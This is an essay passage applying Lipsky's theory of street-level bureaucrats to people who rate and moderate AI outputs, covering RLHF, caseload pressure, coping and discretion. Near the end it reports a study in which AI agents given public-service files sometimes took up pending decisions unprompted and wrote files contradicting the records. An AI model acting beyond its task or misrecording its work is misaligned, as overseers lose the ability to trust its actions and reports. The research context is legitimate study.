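# Human reviewers in AI oversight as street-level bureaucrats

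## The reviewers, their work and the idea of a street-level bureaucrat

Companies that run AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce and what users do with them. Some compare two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. Others read conversations that software has flagged and decide whether the user broke a rule, and occasionally whether to tell the police. They often work quickly, following written instructions that leave many cases undecided.

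Governments have long relied on workers in the same position. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, welfare caseworkers, inspectors and other frontline public workers who have considerable discretion in applying policy to individual cases. Lipsky argued that policy is, in the end, what these workers do. If the same is true of AI review, a company's published rules describe only what it hopes to enforce, and anyone who wants to know which values its systems and bans reflect has to study the reviewers too.

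### Three kinds of reviewer

Here, "reviewer" means anyone who judges AI outputs, user content or flagged conversations on an organization's behalf. The work divides roughly into three jobs, though one person may do more than one.

Raters, also called annotators or labelers, score or compare model outputs, and developers use the results to train or evaluate models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one such team of hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and rate and critique its replies. Part of their task is to make the chatbot less sycophantic (less eager to flatter and agree) and to stop it presenting itself as a person. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

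Some raters now write the standard as well as apply it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on people who train AI to do their old jobs, tells the story of a former content marketer under the false name Katya. Katya joined a project where several hundred people wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. On a later project, Katya scored real users' chats on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Lists of criteria like these matter because an AI grader, a model that rates answers in place of a person, can apply one list to any number of answers.

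Content reviewers, or moderators, decide whether a piece of content breaks a platform's or an AI company's rules. Social media companies have employed them for years. Escalation staff, who work above them, receive flagged cases and decide whether to ban the user, issue a warning or refer the case to the authorities. In 2025 OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described "a small team" that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that can ban accounts. A mistake by escalation staff directly affects one user, or the person that user was threatening, whereas a rater's mistake has little effect within a large body of data.

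### One answer on its way through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a thriller scene in which a man tracks his former wife through her phone. In the scene the chatbot writes, the man installs a certain type of app and hides its icon. Either a novelist or a stalker might want exactly that detail.

The company's policy staff have already written guidelines, the instructions that set out how reviewers should judge a case. Such a rule might resemble the aim OpenAI states for its models in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is to allow neutral questions about violence, for instance for factual or educational reasons, while leaving out "detailed, operational instructions". A rule like that is sensible, but it does not settle how much detail makes a scene operational, so somebody has to decide.

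The conversation can reach a reviewer's queue if it is sampled for training or flagged by an automated detection system. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that personal ChatGPT conversations may be used for training unless the user opts out. Conversations from business accounts are excluded unless the organization opts in. The Project Lily contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they review a conversation, though it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

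In the training route, a rater sees the user's request next to two candidate answers. Answer A is the scene described above, and answer B tells the same story but keeps the tracking vague. The first rater chooses A, because it is the better scene and the guidelines permit fiction.

A second person may then rate the same pair without seeing the first choice, or may audit the first rater's work. Some projects use several such checks. Handshake AI, a company that recruits professionals to write training tasks for OpenAI, reviews the tasks twice in-house, and OpenAI reviews them a third time. On other OpenAI projects, some contractors are assigned to review other contractors. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that these reviewers also look for signs that a colleague has used a chatbot to do the rating.

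Suppose two more raters look at the thriller scene and both prefer B. The company now has to combine three opinions into one record, a step called aggregation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosopher's analysis of what raters are for, distinguishes two ways of doing this. The company can take a majority vote, which records only that B won, or record the proportion, two to one for B, which preserves the first rater's dissent. This choice determines whether a minority of raters has any influence on the model.

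On the enforcement route, OpenAI says that a trained reviewer reads the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag as low risk, find a violation, or send the case up for a fuller investigation. A user found in violation may lose the account and can appeal. The investigators who receive the escalated cases assess risk with "structured criteria", and OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It calls its criteria for referral "flexible", because a user may plan violence without naming the target, the means or the time. In the thriller case, a reviewer will probably dismiss the flag after finding a chapter outline earlier in the chat, but probably not after finding angry messages about a custody dispute, even though the flagged passage is identical.

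### How ratings train a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This makes the model fluent, but it also reproduces what the text contained, including harmful and biased passages. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters' choices shape the model's behavior.

The choices themselves, thousands of records of which output raters preferred, are the preference data. Engineers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the commonest version, the gap between two scores predicts how raters would split:

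probability that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for answer A predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, fine-tuning, the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the original model toward answers that score well. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train the original model directly on the raters' choices.

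None of the three raters in the example wrote a rule about detail in fiction. But if most raters prefer the vaguer scene in such pairs, the reward model will score vaguer scenes higher and the chatbot will write vaguer thrillers for all users, including the novelists.

Companies check reviewers in two main ways. A gold question is a test item with a known approved answer, mixed into the ordinary work so that the reviewer cannot tell it apart. Inter-rater agreement is how often reviewers give the same answer to the same item, and analysts usually correct it for chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

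kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything in the queue is harmless. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of answers at random will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If real reviewers with the same approval rates agree on 90% of items, their kappa is only about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

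Gold questions measure how closely a reviewer's answers match those of whoever wrote the answer key. Agreement measures only how closely reviewers' answers match each other, so ten reviewers who have all picked up the same bad shortcut will score very well on it.

### Who employs the reviewers, and how many there are

Nobody has a good count of the reviewers. Reporting from 2025 and 2026 gives figures for single projects and companies, and some very loose totals. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Mercor, a labor platform that has supplied both OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, as 凤凰网 reported. Digital Today, relaying Business Insider, put the Handshake AI project at 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. In a study of the data annotation industry's contribution to the American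 economy, hosted on the vendor Scale AI's site, Oxford Economics (2025) counted earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people.

*Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data workers. It uses the term for people who tag, transcribe and process many kinds of data, so the number of reviewers can't be inferred from this estimate.

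Some reviewers work for the AI companies themselves. OpenAI tells users that its authorized personnel and outside service providers may read their content to improve models or investigate abuse. Much of the rating, though, is done by teams that outsourcing firms hire and manage for clients. One of these firms, GlobalLogic, rates chatbot answers for Google. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces *Guardian* reporting in which GlobalLogic workers said that a group of 25 "super raters" in 2023 had grown to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States.

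Labor platforms instead connect a client with a large pool of remote independent contractors, and some pay by the task, in many cases only if the client approves the result, according to SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies. Others pay by the hour. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Meta has used the platforms Alignerr and Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, to find people who review conversations with its chatbots.

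These arrangements separate the people who write the rules from the people who apply them. Katya's managers referred to the company behind the project only as "the client". Du and Okolo mention Kenyan labelers who did not know that Remotasks, the platform they worked for, belonged to Scale AI. The two groups also tend to differ in age, income and country. *New Report by AFP* (2025) summarizes the researcher Antonio Casilli's findings that data labelers are generally between 18 and 30, earn little for their level of education and mostly live in low-wage countries, although the industry is now recruiting more in America and Europe for specialist work.

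Cox put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million, a figure from February 2026. By December OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion users a week, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. Reviewers can read only a small fraction of what users write. If 10,000 contractors each read 100 conversations a day without a day off, they would read 7 million a week, about one for every 170 users. Training then carries their judgements on those conversations over to everyone else's.

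### Lipsky's claim and the question it raises

Lipsky first set out the idea of the street-level bureaucrat in a 1969 paper and developed it in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. For example, on a road with a speed limit of 50, an officer with a radar gun can fine a speeding driver, give a warning or do nothing. If the officers there habitually ignore anyone driving below 57, the limit in practice is 57, even though no legislature voted for it. Lipsky thought that much of government works like this, and he attributed it more to the conditions of the job, chiefly scarce time and unclear rules, than to disobedience.

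Four terms from this way of thinking recur below. Discretion is a worker's freedom to choose among outcomes when the rules allow more than one or don't settle the matter. The officer has discretion when choosing between a fine and a warning, as does the rater when deciding whether a hidden app icon counts as an operational detail.

Caseload pressure means having too many cases, or too little time for each, to judge them carefully. Du and Okolo report that some data workers in Africa and Asia go through 1,000 cases in a shift. Even a twenty-hour shift would leave an average of only 72 seconds for each case.

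Coping is the set of routines workers adopt to get through such a load, including shortcuts, defaults and a preference for easy cases. For example, the officer stops only the fastest cars, and a rater might learn to pick the longer answer whenever two seem close.

Drift is the gap between the values an organization states and those its reviewers' decisions enforce. Drift from a speed limit can be given as a number, such as seven units of speed, but drift in AI review rarely can, which is one reason it is hard to study. Coping does not always cause drift, since some shortcuts lead to the same answer as slow reading.

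The question for the evidence is whether AI review enforces the values of the people who wrote the rules or of the people who apply them, and what shifts it from one to the other. It may enforce neither group's values. For example, a hurried rater who always picks the longer answer enforces a preference for length that the company did not ask for and that the rater may not hold.

Whether drift is a fault depends on what the reviewers are there to do. Coyne separates three roles that developers tend to confuse. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Any departure from what the designers would have said is then an error, which gold questions are well suited to catch. Raters may instead supply evidence, about the facts or about what a community finds offensive, so a rater who disagrees with the designers may be telling them something they need to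 know. Or raters may represent the public, with some authority to settle the matter, and an answer key written by the company would defeat the purpose.

Most of the concern about drift assumes the first role. That assumption fits the enforcement route fairly well, since a user facing a ban has reason to expect the published rules rather than one reviewer's version of them. It fits less well when a company asks people around the world which of two answers they prefer. In that case, the same departure from the guidelines can be either a failure of control or the information the company was paying for.

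## How scarce time and vague rules change policy at the front line

Lipsky wanted to explain why public agencies so often treat people in ways their own rules forbid, even when most of the staff mean well. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), he described three pressures on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges: too few resources, threats to their safety or authority, and unclear or contradictory expectations. He gave the full argument in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which listed five conditions that frontline jobs usually share: resources are chronically short, demand grows to meet supply, the agency's goals are vague or in conflict, progress toward them is hard to measure, and most clients have nowhere else to go.

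Lipsky argued that working conditions cause these habits. He expected different people in the same conditions to develop similar habits, and expected the habits to change if the conditions did. For example, legal aid lawyers given only four or five cases at a time would behave differently from lawyers in an overloaded office. The book relies on observation and other researchers' case studies, which make this explanation plausible but can't isolate the effect of working conditions. The trials and natural experiments in a later section come closer to measuring how time limits affect officials' decisions.

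### Why better rules don't remove discretion

Lipsky doubted that an agency could prevent all this by writing clearer rules. Many situations, such as a fight that a police officer has to break up, are too varied for anyone to write down in advance. In other situations people want workers to use judgement. They expect a judge to consider the circumstances of an offence and a teacher to notice what a particular child needs. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and leads clients to believe that the worker can help them.

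Adding rules may not help either. American welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that caseworkers could consistently follow only the most basic ones. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law. Workers who cannot apply every rule have to use discretion in choosing which ones to apply.

Frontline workers can use exceptions to get around even a precise rule. Hospitals run by the Veterans Administration, which provided care for American ex-soldiers, could treat only people they admitted to a bed. The one exception was for care shortly before a planned admission, such as blood tests. Few of the patients whom doctors listed under this exception were ever admitted. When the agency permitted outpatient treatment, one hospital took 148 people into the new program in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved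 directly from the list to the program. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had already been using the exception to treat outpatients.

### Too many cases, however many staff

Lipsky described the shortage of time more fully than any other shortage. Legal aid lawyers were each responsible for perhaps 80 to 100 clients but actively worked for about a dozen. In one criminal court, an observer found that 72% of cases took a minute or less. A police officer without time to find out who started a bar fight arrests both people.

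Hiring more staff may not relieve the shortage of time, because free services attract people who had previously stayed away. Lipsky compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew in enough drivers to restore the traffic jam. The hidden demand can be very large. One estimate from the end of the 1960s was that poor Americans needed 49,000 lawyers, when about 4,000 were serving them.

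New staff can also spend all their time on the backlog. Suppose each caseworker is assigned 100 clients but has time for only twelve. A new colleague takes over some of the neglected files and also has time for twelve. The agency now serves more clients, but those already being served get no more attention than before.

Small improvements may not change habits either. If a school with 300 pupils in classes of 30 hires one more teacher, the average class falls to about 27. The teachers will welcome that, but Lipsky did not expect them to handle discipline differently even in classes of 25. Workloads might have to fall below some threshold, which the book does not specify, before practice changes noticeably.

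### Conflicting goals and convenient numbers

Legislators often leave a dispute for the agency to settle. Welfare programs are supposed to support people but also reduce their dependence on support. Police officers are supposed to enforce the law but also keep the peace, which may mean overlooking an offence. The caseworker or officer then has to settle the conflict between these goals one case at a time.

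The agency's own needs add another conflict, since attention to one person delays everyone behind them. Lipsky cites Martin Levin's study of criminal courts, which found that judges tended to treat getting through their caseload as an end in itself. Nobody had told them that speed mattered more than justice, but they faced the demand for speed every day.

Supervisors also cannot easily tell whether a decision was right. If a training program places 40% of its trainees in jobs, that may be excellent or poor, depending on who enrolled and how many would have found work anyway. Agencies therefore measure what they can count, and workers' behavior tends, in Lipsky's words, to "drift toward compatibility with the ways the organization is evaluated". When an employment office studied by the sociologist Peter Blau began to judge counselors by how many people they placed, the counselors shifted their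 efforts to people who were easy to place. Police officers can meet a traffic-ticket quota in one day, or make serious crime appear to fall by recording burglaries as larcenies.

Unhappy customers of a business might correct some of this by leaving, but people who depend on welfare can't leave, and an agency with a long queue loses nothing when one applicant gives up. Clients also rarely see how the agency treats others, so they may not know they are being treated badly. They do have some leverage, because arguing or appealing takes up scarce time. Workers therefore learn to keep clients compliant as well as get through cases.

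### Rationing, simplifying and sorting

An agency that cannot charge for its service can still make it hard to get. Lipsky describes waiting, paperwork, confusing language and humiliation as ways of rationing, whether or not anyone intends them that way. In one legal aid program, about 40% of the people who got an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some may have solved their problem, while others may have lost hope of getting help. Boston housing inspectors could drop a complaint after three visits if nobody was home each time, and some became good at timing their visits for when nobody would be there.

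Front-line workers simplify clients' cases while talking to them. Carl Hosticka, whose research Lipsky reports, observed legal aid lawyers interviewing clients. These lawyers saw themselves as champions of the poor, and listening was one of their professional norms. In an average 35-minute interview, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. When clients tried to tell their stories in their own way, the lawyers kept returning to intake forms organized around familiar types of case.

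A form like this saves time, but it makes mistakes hard to notice. A lawyer who asks only about the usual problems will hear mostly about those, and will conclude that most clients have them. Police officers who watch young Black men more closely will arrest more of them, which seems to justify the closer watch. Lipsky thought the need to sort people quickly comes before any particular prejudice, but makes workers receptive to the prejudices already around them. He therefore expected abstract seminars on race relations to achieve less than training that gave workers another way to manage the job.

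Thousands of small decisions of this kind can produce a policy that nobody adopted. American draft boards applied general regulations case by case, and their routines favored the sons of fairly affluent families over those of working-class families. In what Lipsky called a paradox, managers may even depend on routines that break their own rules, because the agency could not get through its work without them.

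### The same rule with half the time

A small calculation helps show the mechanism. The numbers are illustrative, but raters have reported that their time was cut from 30 minutes to 15.

Suppose a reviewer can handle a case in two ways. A careful review takes 25 minutes and misses 10% of violations. A shortcut takes 5 minutes and misses 40%. The employer allows an average of T minutes for each case, and the reviewer is conscientious, so careful reviews fill as much of the time as possible. If a share s of cases gets a careful review, the average time is 25s + 5(1 − s), which has to equal T. Solving for s gives:

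share reviewed carefully = (T − 5) / (25 − 5), up to a maximum of 1

share of violations missed = 10% × s + 40% × (1 − s)

| Minutes allowed per case | Cases reviewed carefully | Violations missed | Cases in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 10% | 16 |
| 25 | 100% | 10% | about 19 |
| 20 | 75% | 17.5% | 24 |
| 15 | 50% | 25% | 32 |
| 10 | 25% | 32.5% | 48 |

Cutting the time allowed for a review from 30 minutes to 15 raises the share of missed violations from 10% to 25%, even though the rules and the reviewer's effort stay the same.

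The damage is easy to overlook. Cutting review time from 30 minutes to 25 does no harm because the reviewer had five minutes to spare, so a manager who tries a small cut may conclude that larger ones are safe. Below 25 minutes, each minute removed raises the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points. Output figures still improve. If one case in ten contains a violation, the average number caught per shift rises from 1.44 at the slower pace to 2.4 at the faster one. Only someone who rechecks the cases that passed will notice that a larger share of violations is getting through.

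The calculation assumes careful reviews are spread randomly across cases. A reviewer who can recognize the difficult cases will do better than the table shows, and one who saves time by avoiding them will do worse. The calculation also assumes the reviewer would go back to careful work as soon as there was time again. Lipsky's doubts about small reductions in workload are a reason to think the shortcut may by then have become a habit.

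### Moving toward clients, away from them or against them

Hurrying is only one way frontline workers cope with stress. *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed research published between 1981 and 2014 and sorted their ways of coping into three families.

Workers move toward clients when they bend or break a rule for someone, put one person ahead of others, or give up their own time and money. They move away when they ration the service or handle everyone by the same routine. They move against clients when they become hostile, or apply rules rigidly to keep control. A worker's profession, workload and degree of discretion help explain which of these they do. A questionnaire from a later project, reproduced in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, measures working overtime, which is one way of moving toward clients. Its six statements, such as "I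 work on my days off to serve my clients", give a total score from 0 to 36.

Tummers and colleagues found that workers often go out of their way to help clients even under heavy pressure, a kinder picture than much of Lipsky's book gives. The finding needs some caution, because researchers who rely on workers' own accounts will probably hear more about staying late for a client than about avoiding one.

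An official who moves toward a client is not necessarily following the policy. The Veterans Administration doctors helped their patients by evading a rule, while an official who applies every rule coldly may be doing what the legislature asked. Policy can therefore drift because of kindness as well as haste, and an agency that looks only for lazy or hostile workers will miss some of the drift.

Newer reviews mostly support Lipsky's emphasis on the job over the person. *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), which covers 165 studies, links most coping behavior to organizational and environmental factors. It found no association between most coping behavior and personal factors, which researchers often stress. The review adds a fourth family of coping, moving with clients, in which workers deliberately involve people in decisions about their own cases. These associations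 come from very different studies, so they don't prove that better conditions would produce better behavior.

Workers also cope mentally. Edri-Peer and Cohen (2026), in *Street-level bureaucrats’ cognitive coping during public service delivery*, reviewed 129 studies and found compassion and empathy alongside cynicism, emotional detachment and moral licensing, in which a person's past good conduct seems to excuse a lapse. Lipsky had similarly expected that workers who cannot do the job as they first imagined it would lower their idea of what the job requires, or of what their clients deserve, which makes the gap between the imagined job and the real one easier to live with.

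### Zacka's three dispositions

In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka examines this change, drawing on eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States. He started on the day the office stopped seeing people without appointments, just as the season for heating assistance began. Many of the people he had to turn away had taken time off work to come.

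A man with two screaming children shouted at Zacka, who was working as a receptionist. Zacka felt an urge to drop everything and help, then an urge to put the man in his place. He stared blankly and said that he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager with a free slot told Zacka to send in anyone who seemed to need it. Zacka did have discretion, and he found that he could hide it by saying he was just doing his job.

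Over time, impulses like these can become a fixed way of seeing the work. The caregiver attends to need, the enforcer looks for people who abuse the system, and the indifferent worker processes cases without becoming involved. Zacka treats all three as pathologies, because the job demands fairness, responsiveness, respect and efficiency at the same time. A caregiver may give an hour to the person in tears while quieter people wait. An enforcer protects public money but treats honest applicants as suspects. The indifferent worker keeps the queue moving but overlooks the person whose case is unusual.

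This adds to Lipsky's account. Scarce time and vague rules may explain why workers depart from policy, but they don't fully explain which direction workers go. Two workers in the same office, with the same caseload and manual, may go in opposite directions, and a supervisor who looked only at the average of their decisions might see no problem.

When the rules don't settle a case, workers rarely decide entirely alone. Zacka describes informal taxonomies that colleagues develop to sort clients and situations. A team might distinguish people who are confused from people who are manipulating the system, though no manual contains either category. Colleagues also discuss difficult cases and question each other's choices, which holds them accountable in a way that a distant manager cannot. This works better when the team contains different dispositions, since a caregiver will challenge an enforcer's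 suspicions and have to defend their own exceptions in turn. If everyone leans the same way, the conversation may only make them more confident. Lipsky feared this, and thought that workers look to like-minded peers to confirm what they already do.

Zacka still defends discretion because someone has to interpret vague instructions, balance conflicting values and decide who comes first when there isn't enough for everyone. Public agencies therefore need workers with good moral judgement, but the working conditions they create tend to wear it down. On this view, reform should protect workers' ability to judge, since stricter rules cannot replace it.

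### Who benefits from an exception

The case against discretion starts from the fact that some people do not benefit from it. *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery* (Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ideals that people often conflate when making this case: equality, which means treating like cases alike, and equity, which means treating different cases differently so that people end up with more equal outcomes. Discretion threatens equality when workers act on stereotypes, but equity requires discretion because someone has to notice how cases differ.

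Two of Lipsky's examples show how hard it can be to separate good exceptions from bad ones. New York State introduced severe mandatory prison sentences for drug dealers. The law also covered addicts who occasionally sold a dose of their own methadone, and their minimum sentence was life imprisonment. District attorney Richard Kuh charged these addicts with lesser crimes that carried what he considered a fair penalty, and a newspaper editorial praised him for it.

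In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its projects, but the plan failed. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many staff wanted to keep the better projects for the elderly white applicants they had traditionally favored. They told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and found their files while other applicants' files went missing. Some housing managers failed to report vacancies or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst apartments.

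Kuh and the Boston staff each faced a rule meant to remove their discretion, thought its results were wrong, and used the discretion they had left to produce different ones. Most readers will approve of one and not the other. Their reasons come from the values involved, not the structure of the job, so anyone who defends discretion in general has to accept both.

Generosity can be unequal too. Einat Lavee, in Raaphorst and colleagues' collection, discusses frontline workers who buy food for clients, counsel them after hours or ask personal contacts for favors. This may help someone the formal service has failed, but it also means that what a client receives depends partly on the worker's own money, connections and sympathies. Gabriela Lotta adds that political leaders can influence these sympathies. In Brazil, police officers reportedly felt encouraged by President Jair Bolsonaro to use violence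 against groups he had labeled adversaries.

Defenders can reply that the Boston rule only pushed discretion into lost files and unreported vacancies, where it was harder to see. That is a good reason to doubt that rules alone will work, but it does not make the hidden discretion acceptable. Discussion among colleagues does not solve the problem either, because the Boston staff might well have approved of each other's choices, and applicants who never hear about a vacancy cannot appeal. The objection is strongest where nobody outside the team can see the pattern, and weaker where the agency records exceptions, compares them across groups and lets the people affected challenge them.

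### When to spend an exception

Most of this literature considers exceptions one at a time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) considers what happens when a worker can make only a limited number of exceptions. The limit need not be official, because each exception may use up a scarce place in a housing program or some of a supervisor's patience.

In their model, two households arrive in each period and there is one place to give. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the worker can then override the rule and gain the difference. The worker has K overrides to last for T periods and wants the largest total benefit. The best strategy is to override only if:

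gain from overriding now ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of periods left, including the current one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit the worker can expect from a given position. The right-hand side is therefore the future benefit the worker gives up by having one fewer override.

Suppose a worker has two periods and one override, and the benefit to each household follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 points, so small benefits are common and large ones increasingly rare. Half the time, the default is already the better choice and overriding it gains nothing. The other half of the time, overriding gains an average of 10 points, so the average gain over all cases is 5. Because the worker can expect to gain 5 points by saving the override for the last period, they should use it in the first period only for a gain of at least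 5, which happens about 30% of the time.

If every benefit doubles, the threshold for an override doubles too, so the worker still overrides 30% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, across a broad class of distributions. How often the worker should override therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, not on the size of the benefits. If a few cases offer enormous gains, the worker does better to wait for them. In the two-period problem, the chance of overriding in the first period falls from about 32% to 20% as the tail of a lognormal distribution gets heavier. With twenty periods and five overrides, a patient worker facing a heavy tail makes most exceptions near the end, but spreads them almost evenly when the gains are more alike.

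Pokharel and colleagues compared these ideas with records from homelessness services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no formula to override, so the researchers inferred one by training a short decision tree, a series of simple questions about a household, to predict placements from 34 characteristics. They then counted every placement that differed from the prediction as discretionary.

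How often caseworkers made exceptions varied with which program had openings. After weeks with one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more departures from transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would use shelter for a household predicted to get transitional housing were 19% lower. After weeks with one standard deviation more departures from shelter, those odds were 16% higher. Exceptions in the other direction, from shelter up to transitional housing, became less common after shelter places opened, but there was only weak evidence that they increased when transitional places opened.

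The odds of an exception were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and about 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year begins. Caseworkers may have used up a limited stock early. But households that wait through a weekend may also arrive in a worse state, which would change the mix of cases on Monday. According to the paper, its data cannot separate the two explanations.

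The results are consistent with rationed discretion, but they are a loose test of the model. Nobody observed the gain from each exception or a fixed limit on the number of exceptions. Some apparent exceptions may be placements where the caseworker considered something that the tree left out, although changing the tree's depth made little difference to the main estimates. The model also assumes that workers use exceptions only to increase total benefit, which would not describe the Boston housing staff.

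The reviewer in the earlier calculation also faces the problem of timing. At an average of 15 minutes per case, an eight-hour shift covers thirty-two cases, with enough time to review sixteen of them carefully. A reviewer who uses the careful reviews on the first sixteen cases has 80 minutes left for the rest, and a violation near the end of the shift is then four times as likely to be missed as one near the beginning. It would be better to save the careful reviews for the cases that need them. But while the caseworker in the model knows the gain from an override before deciding whether to use one, a reviewer often has to read a case carefully to find out whether it needed careful reading.

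## Does the theory fit people who review AI?

Lipsky developed the theory by studying officials who met their clients, worked for the government and generally had secure jobs. Few AI reviewers fit that description, but they do share the officials' crowded schedules and unclear instructions. Whether the theory fits them depends on which features of the job produce the habits the theory describes.

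### Reflection before and after a decision

Some computer scientists have used the theory to explain why software makes mistakes that a person in the same job would avoid. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argued in *Street–Level Algorithms* that a person who meets a strange case can notice that it is strange, ask what the rule is for, and adjust their understanding of the rule before deciding. An algorithm trained on past cases applies the decision boundary it has already learned, often with high confidence. Its developers can correct it only after it has decided, usually because somebody complained.

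Their clearest example comes from Facebook. In 2008, mothers protested when the company acted against photographs of them breastfeeding, and it changed its nudity rule to allow such pictures. Its moderation team then had to decide whether the new rule covered pictures in which the baby was not actually feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The team debated what each answer would imply and extended the rule as it went. Facebook later used an algorithm to detect nudity, which simply removed several of these kinds of picture.

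Alkhatib and Bernstein doubted that more training data would solve this, because culture keeps changing and the new data arrives after the decisions. YouTube's software stopped showing advertisements on some videos with "transgender" in the title, but treated them normally once their creators removed the word. By the time YouTube apologized, the creators had already lost income.

A rater's work fits both sides of this contrast. The rater who reads the thriller scene with the hidden app icon can stop and ask what the rule against operational detail is meant to prevent. But if the rater records only a preference for answer B, the reward model learns from the choice and not the reasoning behind it. A content reviewer's reflection has a more direct effect because the reviewer decides what happens to the case.

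The contrast with software is also less sharp than it was in 2019. A current language model can read a guideline and an unfamiliar case, and write out how the guideline applies before it answers. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, argue that AI agents built on such models now exercise discretion themselves, without the professional norms, accountability or local knowledge of a caseworker. They gave ten models the files of imaginary public services, such as a city allocating a participatory budget, and told them to "have a look at the files and see what needs doing". Nine of the models worked on a pending decision in only about 3% of runs. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 87%, but in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Several of these models were small and none is among today's strongest, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.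 They do suggest a kind of failure that Lipsky had no reason to discuss, in which a worker reads all the files without making a decision.

Reflecting on a case also doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to prioritize real people who needed services. The rankings varied between models and between runs of the same model, and they differed from the official vulnerability scores, although the models' choices between pairs of people resembled those of ordinary human judges. Unlike a police officer, who can remember yesterday's decision in a similar case, a model that starts afresh each time has no record of its earlier decisions.

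### Where automation leaves human discretion

Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledged that they had left out the conflict between frontline workers and their managers, which is central to Lipsky's account. They also said little about people and algorithms working together. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues addressed this second omission in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (2020). They drew on the work of Michel Crozier, a French sociologist who studied organizations that tried to govern everything by rules.

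One of Crozier's cases was a state-owned industrial monopoly in France. Its rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns, which nobody could predict and only the maintenance workers could repair. These workers could therefore decide how and when to do the repairs, which gave them power they did not have under the rules. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that automation similarly moves discretion to whatever part of the process the algorithm cannot settle.

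The idea has been applied to a system in Los Angeles that ranked homeless people by their answers to a survey and matched them with housing. The ranking was automatic, but people recorded the answers. Data collectors at different agencies judged the same applicants differently, influenced by the applicants' attitudes and by their own ideas of how the system should work. An official who looked only at the algorithm would have missed these differences, because it applied the same rule to everyone.

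Raters are more like these data collectors than like police officers, because their influence comes from what they enter into a system that somebody else runs. The idea also suggests that as AI graders take over more of the rating, people will have less say over ordinary answers and more over the cases the graders can't settle and the lists of criteria they apply. Katya, the former marketer, already had this kind of discretion when she wrote such lists. Pääkkönen and colleagues reinterpreted published cases and did not test the idea on new ones, so it is best read as advice on where to look for discretion.

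### One harmfulness rating in three roles

Whether a rating shows drift depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has. Suppose a company asks eleven raters whether the thriller scene with the tracking app is harmful. Seven say yes and four say no. The designers would have said no if they had found time to look.

If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement, then seven of them are wrong. The designers can freely overrule them, and a majority vote would put the wrong answer into the training data. The company should choose raters who tend to judge as the designers would, and can ask them which answer best fits company policy. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and counted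 it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

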